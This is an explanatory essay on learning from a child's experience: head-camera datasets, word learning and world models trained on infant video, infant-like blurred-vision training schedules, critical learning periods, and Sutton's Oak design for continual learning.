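Training a model on head-camera recordings can show how much a general learning method can get from a child's own experience. Most of this work uses one of two collections, SAYCam or BabyView. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes SAYCam, the older of the two, as about 500 hours of video from three children, recorded for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, list SAYCam's drawbacks: the pictures are blurry, the camera often misses the child's hands, and all three children were the first-born of academics. They recorded BabyView with a better camera mounted on a safety helmet, with a view tall enough to take in both an adult's face and a toy in the child's hands. The first release has 868 hours from 31 families, though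 in 24 of them at least one parent has a graduate degree. The BabyView project's *Dataset* page reports that a later release has 1,428 hours. The project's goal is 4,000 hours, which it equates to one year of a child's life.

### Words from 61 hours of one child's life

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a fairly general network could learn what words refer to from one child's SAYCam recordings. The network was trained on 600,000 video frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances. These came from 61 hours of video recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old, or about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours over that period. DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme helped to fund the work.

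The model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. For frame $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the error is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}$$

where $v_i$ represents the frame, $u_i$ represents the utterance spoken at the time, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. The error is small only if the frame fits its own utterance much better than it fits the others in the batch. This is called contrastive learning. OpenAI's CLIP learned in the same way from 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

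The researchers tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, one of which showed a ball. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Over 22 common words, the model chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, not far behind CLIP's 66.7 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the model must have learned from what the child saw while people were talking.

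The model did much worse with pictures unlike those in the child's home. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against plain white backgrounds, it scored 34.7 per cent and CLIP scored 99.4. Some of the objects' names were rare in the recordings, and "kayak" came up only three times. The model also mixed up "hand" and "sand", because people mostly talked about the child's hands when the child was playing in sand.

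Vong and colleagues concluded that a child could begin learning words without strong built-in assumptions about what words mean. Their result supports this for common nouns. However, the model was given transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and it went through the recordings many times. It also benefited from the child's choices about where to look.

More data of the same kind brought little improvement. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcripts to train models on recordings from all three SAYCam children. For the original child, about 3.5 times as much data raised the score on the 22 words from 56.9 to 63.2 per cent. On a new test with 41 words, models trained on each child separately scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things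 the camera couldn't see.

### Why loosely matched speech is hard to learn from

Parents rarely describe what their child is looking at. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to score how well each utterance in part of BabyView matched what was in view. About 13 per cent of utterances matched closely, ranging from roughly 8 to 16 per cent across families. People talked to other adults, or about things that weren't there, as in "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows". The method misses some real matches, such as when a toy comes into view two seconds after someone names it.

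Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, measured the effect of this on learning. They calculated an alignment score for several collections of training data:

1. They used CLIP to rate the similarity of every utterance or caption to the picture that went with it. Call the distribution of these ratings $P$.
2. They shuffled the utterances and rated the pairs again, which gave a second distribution, $Q$.
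3. They measured how far apart the two distributions were.

The measure in the last step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$A = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. $A$ is 0 if real pairs get the same ratings as shuffled ones, and 1 if the two sets of ratings don't overlap at all.

BabyView scored 0.012 and a collection of captioned pictures scored 0.916. Suppose someone sees only a pair's similarity rating and has to guess whether the pair is real or shuffled, when half the pairs are real. By the definition of $A$, they could be right at most about 56 per cent of the time for BabyView, but at least 95 per cent of the time for the captioned pictures. CLIP probably underrates BabyView, because it was trained on tidy web pictures. Tan and colleagues found that people could match some frames and utterances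 that CLIP rated as poor fits. But a newer model made for video as well as pictures gave a similar contrast, with 0.059 for BabyView and 0.969 for the captioned pictures.

Lin and colleagues then trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on similar amounts of data from each collection. One was contrastive, and the other learned to produce the words from the picture. The test covered nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

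| Training data | Alignment score | Contrastive model | Word-producing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (863 hours) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned pictures | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

These results conflict less with those of Vong and colleagues than they seem to. Their 2024 model did well on common nouns in pictures from the same child's home, while this test included rare words and unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as cartoons.

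The training methods make it fairly clear why loose matching between words and pictures harms learning so much. A contrastive model is trained as if every utterance described the frame paired with it. If a parent in the kitchen says "let's go to the park", training pulls "park" towards pictures of kitchens. It also pushes the utterance away from every other frame in the batch, even one that shows a park. If the picture rarely helps to predict the words, the word-producing model can do nearly as well without it, using only which words usually follow each other.

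To check that matching was the cause, Lin and colleagues assigned some of the captions to the wrong pictures. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5 per cent to 64.6 with half the captions shuffled, 61.2 with three-quarters, and 48.8 with all of them. The model still did surprisingly well when only a quarter of the captions were right. BabyView's share of close matches may be about half that, yet the model trained on it learned much less. Blurry views and short utterances, which average five words against ten for the captions, may account for some of the difference.

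As remedies, Lin and colleagues suggest that a model could link particular words to particular parts of a picture, track what people refer to over longer periods, use gaze and pointing as clues, or connect words to actions and their effects. They have set up a public contest in which entrants may train only on BabyView, to find out whether better methods can make up for the loose matching.

Some of these remedies are general, but gaze, pointing and action come from research on children. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, describes a study by the psychologist Chen Yu and colleagues in which parents and toddlers wore eye trackers while they shared a picture book. The children's pointing clarified what a word meant more than their parents' pointing did, and the children learned words more efficiently when they took the lead. A model trained on recordings can use information about where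 the child looked, but it can't point at an object to learn about it. This is a good reason to think that interaction would help a machine, though the study didn't involve one.

### The zero-shot world model

A model trained without speech avoids the matching problem, because every video frame provides something to predict. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, a month before EgoBabyVLM appeared, and got much better results from BabyView. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task without training on it or being given examples of it.

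The model trains on pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches. It sees all of the first frame, $f_1$, but only a random 10 per cent of the patches in the second, $f_2$, and has to predict the rest. Training reduces

$$\lVert f_2 - \Psi(f_1, m) \rVert^2$$

where $m$ stands for the visible patches of the second frame and $\Psi$ is the network.

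The first frame shows what everything looks like. The few patches from the second frame show how the camera and the objects have moved. To predict well, the network has to combine the two, so it learns to treat appearance and motion separately. A few patches are enough for this. In one test, revealing 1 per cent of the second frame cut the prediction error by 65 per cent, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by about 90 per cent.

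Because so few patches control the predicted motion, a researcher can change one and see what the network expects to happen. To find the outline of a cup in a still picture, for example, the program does the following:

1. It takes a patch on the cup and places it slightly to one side in an otherwise hidden second frame. It also leaves the corners of the picture where they were, which tells the network that the camera hasn't moved.
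2. The network predicts the rest of the second frame. If it has learned that the parts of an object move together, it predicts that the whole cup will move and the table won't.
3. The program compares the original picture with the prediction and works out how far each point has moved.
4. It marks the points that moved as belonging to the cup. It repeats this for eight directions and combines the results.

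The comparison in the third step uses the network too. The program adds a small white dot at a point $x$ in the first frame and runs the network with and without the dot. The place where the two predictions differ most is where the network thinks the point has gone:

$$\text{movement of } x = \arg\max \left| \Psi(\tilde f_1, m) - \Psi(f_1, m) \right| - x$$

Here $\tilde f_1$ is the first frame with the dot added. The same procedure can estimate distance. Given pictures from two cameras side by side, like a pair of eyes, the program finds how far a point shifts from one picture to the other, and nearer points shift more.

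### Results against supervised systems

Aw and colleagues trained the model on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, about three months of waking time. They compared it with supervised systems, which had been trained on examples labelled with the right answers. The table gives results for the smaller of their two models, which has 170 million parameters. They trained the V-JEPA 2 model in the table on the same footage. In the version with symmetric masking, the network receives 55 per cent of the patches in each frame, the same total as all of one frame and 10 per cent of the other.

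| Task | World model | Symmetric masking | V-JEPA 2 | Supervised systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 61.6% | 48.2% | 21.5% | 58.0–62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94.2% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 88.3–100% |
| Outlining an object (overlap with the correct outline) | 49.6% | 21.3% | 37.3% | 50.6–62.2% |

These are strong results for a model trained without correct answers, but some of the comparisons favour it. A supervised tracker that sees the whole video, as it was designed to, scores 74.5 per cent at following points. The supervised systems that scored 88 or 89 per cent at judging distance had one picture, while the world model had two. The supervised system that also had two scored 100 per cent. For outlines, the higher figure is from SAM 2, which learned from a huge number of outlines drawn by people. The lower figure is the best result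 from several versions of an older system, and the other versions did much worse.

How the model hides patches affects its performance. Another symmetric version, which saw only 10 per cent of each frame, came close to the standard model at outlining objects, with 47.9 per cent, but was well behind it on the other two tasks.

The model also predicted what would happen when a hand moved an object, for example that pushing one object into another would move both. Its predictions were closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture in at least 94 per cent of trials. The same was true of V-JEPA 2 in only 37 per cent of trials when it was trained on BabyView, but in 96 per cent when it was trained on its usual, much larger collection. Aw and colleagues designed this test themselves and left out hidden objects, because a model that sees only two frames cannot track an object that goes behind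 a screen. The test therefore does not measure object permanence, which is central to core knowledge and to the tests on which earlier V-JEPA models had trouble.

A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months, did about as well on most tasks. So did versions trained on this child's recordings only once, in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Many networks forget earlier material when trained on a stream like this, but these didn't. Training in age order didn't clearly help either, just as it hadn't helped language models trained on children's conversations.

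The model's abilities appeared at different times during training. It reached 80 per cent of its eventual improvement at judging distance after about 5 per cent of training, but took about 70 per cent of training to reach the same point at outlining objects. Aw and colleagues warn that this difference may partly reflect how hard each test is. Nobody has yet given children and the model matching tests to find out whether their abilities develop in the same order.

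### An exception to the bitter lesson?

Aw and colleagues discuss Sutton's essay and place their model between pure learning and the view that children start with extensive knowledge of the world. They think scale is enough when data are abundant, but built-in structure is the right design when data are finite, as they are for a child. They add that search and learning, perhaps in the form of evolution, can find such structure, which makes it "a product, rather than a violation, of the Bitter Lesson".

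The masking rule fits this description fairly well. It assumes only that most of what is visible now will still be there a moment later, perhaps in a different place, and it contains no facts about cups or hands. Sutton could accept it as a meta-method. The rule also contributed more to the model's performance than the special procedures for extracting answers. When Aw and colleagues replaced these procedures with a standard one, which matches the patches with the most similar internal representations, the model still scored 52.6 per cent at following points. With the same method, the version given 55 per cent of each frame scored only 12.7 per cent.

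The procedures are harder to reconcile with Sutton's advice. They added between seven and nine percentage points on each of the three tasks in the table, and people designed them all. The designers decided that an object is whatever moves together, that the program should try eight directions, that it should shift the patch by 25 to 35 pixels, and that fixed corners should mean a fixed camera. Sutton lists objects among the things that designers should leave a system to discover. Aw and colleagues reply that every system needs some instruction about what task to perform, and they compare their procedures to the prompts people give language models. This is a reasonable defence of the term "zero-shot", but a language model learns how to respond to prompts, whereas this network can't work out for itself how to use a shifted patch to find an object.

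They suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain, in a form compact enough to pass through Zador's genomic bottleneck, or that children may learn them. Either is possible, but no search produced the procedures in this model, so the model doesn't show that search can find them. An experiment in which a program invented its own nudges and comparisons, and these worked as well, would be much better evidence.

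They also only partly tested their claim about finite data. Symmetric masking did badly on BabyView, but they didn't report how it does with far more video. If it caught up with the standard model there, that would support the idea that scale makes the structure unnecessary. They did show that the standard model improves with more varied data. A version with a billion parameters, trained on about 7,000 hours of video from the internet and computer-vision collections, scored 61.0 per cent at outlining objects, nearly level with SAM 2. The same network trained on BabyView scored 50.0 per cent, hardly better than the small one. Up to this size, then, the model has been limited by BabyView's recordings rather than by its structure. Someone who only wants a capable vision system would do better to keep the masking rule and find more video.

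The model has also learned no language. It can outline a cup but cannot identify it as a cup, connect it to the word, or recognize that a mug is similar. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to add the speech from the recordings later. That would bring back the problem that the models in EgoBabyVLM failed to overcome. The next frame of a video always depends heavily on the last one, but what a parent says next may have nothing to do with what the child can see. The success of a simple masking rule for motion therefore gives little reason to expect an equally simple rule to work for words.

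## Starting with blurred vision: a test of robustness

A head camera records a sharper and more colourful picture than a young baby sees. Newborns see blurred shapes with little colour and miss faint contrasts. Engineers usually train vision networks on sharp pictures from the start, but some researchers think a newborn's poor eyesight helps it learn. A learner that can't yet make out fine detail has to rely on overall shape, and it may keep doing so after its eyesight improves. If they are right, starting with blurred, less colourful pictures could make a network more robust, even if it doesn't improve accuracy on clean pictures.

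### Texture and shape

Suppose someone takes a picture of an aeroplane and gives the aeroplane the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People call it an aeroplane, while most vision networks are more likely to call it an elephant. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues turned pictures like this into a test. A network's shape bias is

$$B = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

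where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of pictures it names by shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number it names by texture. Pictures that it names wrongly on both counts drop out. A network that named 90 pictures by shape, 10 by texture and 900 by neither would score 0.90, so a high score doesn't mean that a network recognises much.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults score about 0.96 on shape bias and four-year-olds about 0.90. Networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. Networks' reliance on texture may be one reason they are fragile, since snow, noise or a poor camera can ruin a surface pattern while leaving the outline readable. Networks also fail on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

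### Children who missed the blurred stage

Some children are born with cataracts that surgeons remove only years later. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues suggested that these children later have trouble with vision partly because their eyesight is too good when they start to see. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a 2025 paper from the same group, explains the reasoning. The eye keeps maturing while the child is blind, so vision after surgery is sharper than a newborn's, though still below normal. Colour sensitivity reaches normal levels within days. These children therefore skip much of the blurred stage, and later have difficulty with tasks that require combining information across a wide area, such as recognising faces.

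The children also spent years without useful sight, which could explain the same difficulties. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* attributes lasting problems with complex vision to neural circuits that changed during early deprivation. Each extra week of blindness in the first three or four months measurably reduces how sharply a child sees after surgery. No study of these children can easily separate the two explanations, because every child who skipped the blurred stage had been blind first. Researchers can train a network on sharp pictures from the start, with no period of deprivation, so they can at least test whether the blurred stage helps a machine.

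### Twenty-five years of eyesight

Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and turned them into a schedule for degrading training pictures. The schedule, which they call a developmental visual diet, changes three properties of the pictures as training progresses.

The first is acuity, or sharpness. The program blurs each picture by an amount

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \cdot x}$$

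where $w$ is the picture's width in pixels and $x$ is acuity at that age. Someone with acuity of 20/600 has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels and normal vision about 0.3.

For contrast, the program splits the picture into waves, from broad patches of light and dark to fine stripes, and deletes every wave weaker than a threshold:

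$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\, \beta\, (1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ in months, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how high the threshold is at birth and how quickly it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a network with no contrast sensitivity would lose every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. An adult, with $C_t = 1$, loses no waves. For colour, the program mixes a grey version of the picture with the original and raises the original's share from zero at birth to 100 per cent.

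Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 1.5 million pictures of 565 kinds of object, then tested it on sharp pictures. Each pass through the training pictures stood for one, two or four months of life, so the version that aged one month per pass trained longest with simulated poor eyesight. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The four-month version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0 per cent. The two-month version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy, and the one-month version reached a shape bias of 0.90, level with four-year-olds. The two-month version's settings also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

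### Was it the order?

Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the blurred pictures mattered or whether they merely added variety, which developers already do by randomly altering training pictures. They shuffled the ages, so that the network got the same mixture of good and poor eyesight in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a markedly higher shape bias than the shuffled one, and the difference held across three training runs of each. This is better evidence for a childlike order than any of the experiments that sorted text by difficulty.

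They did not test the reverse schedule, from adult sight to newborn sight. The shuffled network also differed from the other in two ways, because it did not start with poor vision and did not end with an unbroken period of good vision. Putting the poor vision halfway through training would show whether it has to come first.

They also trained networks with each part of the schedule separately and in combination. Contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.44 for blur with colour. All three together gave 0.85. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between contrast and blur is large, and it is a problem for the original hypothesis, which was mostly about blur. The gap is probably due to strong, broad waves carrying an object's outline, while weak ones of the same width carry little except faint texture. Blurring keeps both, but the contrast threshold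 removes the weak ones.

### Noise, attacks and hidden shapes

The middle version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures with high levels of noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures damaged by things like heavy compression or missing pixels. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) supports this with a different method. It trained networks without labels on videos of objects, using infant-like colour, sharpness and smooth motion, and each of these made the networks more robust to damaged images.

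Accuracy rose from 17 to 40 per cent against one common adversarial attack and from 11 to 39 per cent against another. But the attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital picture. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked pictures. Lu and colleagues found that it worked well against attacks related to those in training but less well than their schedule against random noise, and that it took 4.6 times as long. The schedule is therefore a quick way to make a network generally more robust, but nobody should rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

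Another test used scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, such as a forest arranged to look like a cat. The slowest-ageing network found the shape in 36 per cent of pictures, compared with 9 per cent for the ordinary network, 21 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison with the chatbots is doubtful, because Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to look for the shape, but the instruction they print only asks for the best of 1,000 labels. A chatbot that named something in the scene had followed that instruction reasonably well. Another ResNet-50, trained on pictures with swapped textures, is a more informative comparison. It was among the best on the standard shape-bias test but found only 14 per cent of the hidden shapes.

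### When early blur does lasting damage

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods, early phases when experience has lasting effects that later experience cannot fully undo. Kittens have one for vision. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes for long enough early in life, the kitten never sees normally with that eye.

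Achille and colleagues imitated a cataract by shrinking small pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, which removed fine detail. They trained a network on these, then switched to sharp pictures and trained it for 160 more passes. If the switch came after the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times the normal level. They then tried 40 passes of blur at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Late in training it did almost none.

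Other handicaps were less serious. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down pictures or scrambled labels. Replacing the pictures with pure noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues think this is because a network learns nothing from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that they have no fine structure.

To find out why networks stopped recovering, they measured how strongly the network's answers depend on its parameters, using a quantity called Fisher information:

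$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $w$ gives label $y$ to picture $x$. The quantity above is large if small changes to the parameters would greatly change the network's answers. In normal training it rose steeply and then fell as accuracy levelled off, and the network was most sensitive to blur while the quantity was high. A normally trained network came to depend mainly on its middle layers, which handle medium-sized detail, while one trained on blurred pictures depended on its last layer. The network trained on blurred pictures reorganised itself only if it was given sharp pictures early.

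*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extended the work to networks with two inputs, one of them blurred at first. Again, a longer period of blur led to lower final accuracy, and the effect was clearer in deeper networks.

The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear, because in both, what a network learns early persists after the pictures improve. Achille and colleagues counted this as damage because they measured accuracy on sharp pictures, where fine detail helps. Lu and colleagues wanted the network to keep preferring outlines, but their middle version lost accuracy as a result, and only the fastest-ageing one gained any. Their schedule was also gentler, because eyesight improved continuously, while Achille's networks switched abruptly from very poor pictures to perfect ones. It is hard to tell from these experiments how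 long the blurred stage can safely last, because the collections of pictures differed so much in size. Forty passes through Achille's 50,000 pictures amounted to about 2 million pictures, not much more than a single pass for Lu's network.

### What scale achieved without a childhood

Enlarging a model had already produced a strong shape bias before Lu and colleagues presented their result as evidence for "guiding how a model learns, not merely how much it learns". In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google described ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on about 4 billion pictures with no infant stage. A fine-tuned version scored 0.87 for shape bias. Lu and colleagues' schedule got a much smaller network to 0.90 with less than a two-thousandth as many pictures. The schedule gave the network a useful head start, but the comparison also fits what Sutton would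 predict, since the general method reached nearly the same score with more data and computation.

Shape bias is only one part of young children's vision. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of visual skills with 388 puzzles that depend as little as possible on language. The solver might have to follow one line through a tangle, match an object to its shadow, or count stacked blocks when some are hidden. Adults averaged 94.1 per cent. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. On a shorter, 20-puzzle version, Gemini did better than three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds. The children all came from one school, with 20 in each age group, so the comparison is rough.

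Chen and colleagues blamed what they call a verbalization bottleneck. They think the models turn a picture into something like a description before reasoning about it, and words can't capture the exact curve of an edge. When one model had to follow lines from pieces of rubbish to the right bins, it switched lines where they crossed. Within one family of models, going from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the score only from 14.6 to 22.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but the model got no better at following lines. Chen and colleagues concluded that progress would probably need new architectures.

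Scores then rose quickly. A table from the July 2026 launch of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published by ProPakistani, gives 90.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for Kimi K3. In these tests the models could write and run Python programs, which might, for example, enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. The scores therefore measure something different from what a child can see unaided, and they overstate how much the models' perception has improved since January. Judged only on solving the puzzles, however, general models with a general tool had almost reached adult level within six months, and there is no sign that an infant-like stage contributed.

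Models still misread some ordinary scenes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about whether the chains in a photograph of horses pulling a plough are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that they hung slack. Elorian chose its examples to show failures, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

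### The missing large trial

Lu and colleagues' largest training set had 1.5 million pictures, and none of their networks had more than about 140 million parameters, so their results don't show whether the schedule would help models as large as those companies now build. This would be unusually easy to test, because the schedule needs only a few formulas applied to pictures that developers already have, while most childlike training needs teachers, recordings or a robot. Large models go through their data only a few times, so the simulated age would have to depend on the share of training completed instead of the number of passes.

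The schedule will probably help less at that scale. ViT-22B was already within a tenth of the adult score, which leaves little shape bias to gain, and early blur did more harm to the deeper networks in the critical-period experiments. The schedule looks more promising for small networks that have to run on a camera or a robot, where bad light and dirty lenses are common and a developer can't simply make the model bigger.

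## Learning throughout life: two rival designs

The vision networks that began with simulated newborn eyesight stopped learning when their training ended. Developers of most AI systems likewise leave the parameters unchanged after release, whereas a child keeps learning. Two current plans aim at continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning from its own experience for as long as it runs, without losing what it learned before. Sutton is trying to build the kind of mind that "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, while Dupoux and colleagues base their design on children and other animals.

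### Imitation and goals

Sutton's case for a new design starts from his claim, in a 2025 interview with Patel, that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen next. An agent that receives rewards can find out whether an action was good, and an agent that predicts events can check its predictions. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, but a model trained to imitate text has no comparable standard of truth to guess at. Sutton therefore denied that imitation gives it prior knowledge in any useful sense.

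Patel replied that imitation lets a model get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then build on those. He added that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the world.

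That answer concedes a lot, because it accepts that a system that starts by imitating people can later acquire a goal and a standard of truth. Physical Intelligence's robots, which learned from demonstrations and then practised, suggest that this can happen outside mathematics too. Sutton's argument is stronger when he says that such learning stops once the system is in use.

Sutton has also become more careful about whether language models count for or against his essay. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They gained enormously from computation, but he expects the finite supply of human text to hold them back. He also called them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and guessed that fluent language makes up a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, but he predicts that something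 else will overtake them.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton founded Oak Lab, a start-up in Toronto, with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at John Carmack's company Keen Technologies, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. They base their work on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't fully model each other, let alone everything else.

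Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on the part of the world the agent is in. A new employee has to learn what particular clients want, which nobody could have taught in advance. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

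Sutton and Javed conclude that machine-generated training data and hand-built simulators can't replace experience. Their interviewer at Sequoia Capital objected that several newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He would have the agent learn its own simulator, which it could correct without engineers.

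Under the hypothesis, an agent will very likely meet things nobody prepared it for, but its parameters don't necessarily have to change. A language model can keep notes about a client in its prompt, and the four-legged robot from Berkeley could adapt to changing ground after training only in simulation. Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can stay in this kind of temporary memory. Sutton wants the parameters to keep changing because language models formed all their concepts that way, and he doesn't want that to happen only once.

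### How Oak is meant to work

The name Oak stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill, consisting of a rule for how to act and a rule for when to stop. Knowledge is what the agent has learned about the results of carrying out its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps by which the agent builds new abstractions. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. With a rattle as the toy, the steps might go like this:

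1. **Feature.** The agent picks out something in its experience, such as the rattling sound.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it learns to grasp the toy and shake it, and to stop when it hears the sound.
4. **Model.** It learns what usually follows from using this skill, including how long it takes and where the toy ends up.
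5. **Planning.** It uses such models to choose between skills, or to combine them, in pursuit of reward.

The agent can then build new features from the ones it has, so its skills may become more abstract. A person planning a trip, for example, thinks about taking a flight, not about each muscle movement on the way to the airport. All the steps run in parallel, according to the blogger galtay's summary of the 2025 talk. The agent ranks its features, sets subtasks only for the best ones, and records how useful everything has been.

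Some rewards take years to arrive, and for these Sutton relies on temporal difference learning, one of the methods that made him famous. The agent learns a value function $V$, which estimates the total future reward from each situation. After every step it calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the old situation, $s'$ is the new one, $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $\gamma$ discounts the future as before. If $\delta$ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Suppose a chess player thinks its chance of winning is 0.50, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.60. Ignoring the discount, $\delta$ is 0.10, so the player learns from the capture long before the game ends.

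Nothing in this loop is specific to rattles, chess or any other part of the world. Sutton told his MIT audience that the core of such a mind might fit into about five pages of code. Oak plays as an infant does, but it has no lesson plan, caregivers or separate training phase. Sutton and Javed take inspiration from babies without treating them as a constraint.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

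Oak needs a network that can learn from a single stream of experience indefinitely, and ordinary deep learning does this badly. Training on something new can overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network may also get worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in a 2024 *Nature* paper. In one experiment, a network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through a long series of tasks. In an early version, from 2023, they reported that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The network had therefore lost the benefit of its extra layers.

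Sutton's explanation is that a new network's random parameters give it a variety of units (the small computing elements in each layer) to build on, but training gradually uses up this variety and nothing replaces it. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which adds one step to ordinary training. After each example, the program gives fresh random parameters to a very small share of the units, chosen from those the network uses least. Training then develops the new units that prove helpful. In their experiments, this kept the network able to learn. Weight decay, the method that let Kim and colleagues train large models on little text, also eased the problem considerably.

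To limit forgetting, Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learning rate, instead of the usual single rate, and having the agent learn these rates from experience too. In response to the same error, a parameter with a rate of 0.1 would move 10,000 times as far as one with a rate of 0.00001. Sutton expects most parameters to end up with tiny rates, which would protect what they store, while a few remain free to change.

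On the podcast, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". At MIT in May 2026, he was more cautious about continual learning as a whole. The Tech quotes him as saying "we don't have it yet", and he gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of Oak. The 2024 experiments support one component of the design, but on problems far smaller than those it is meant for.

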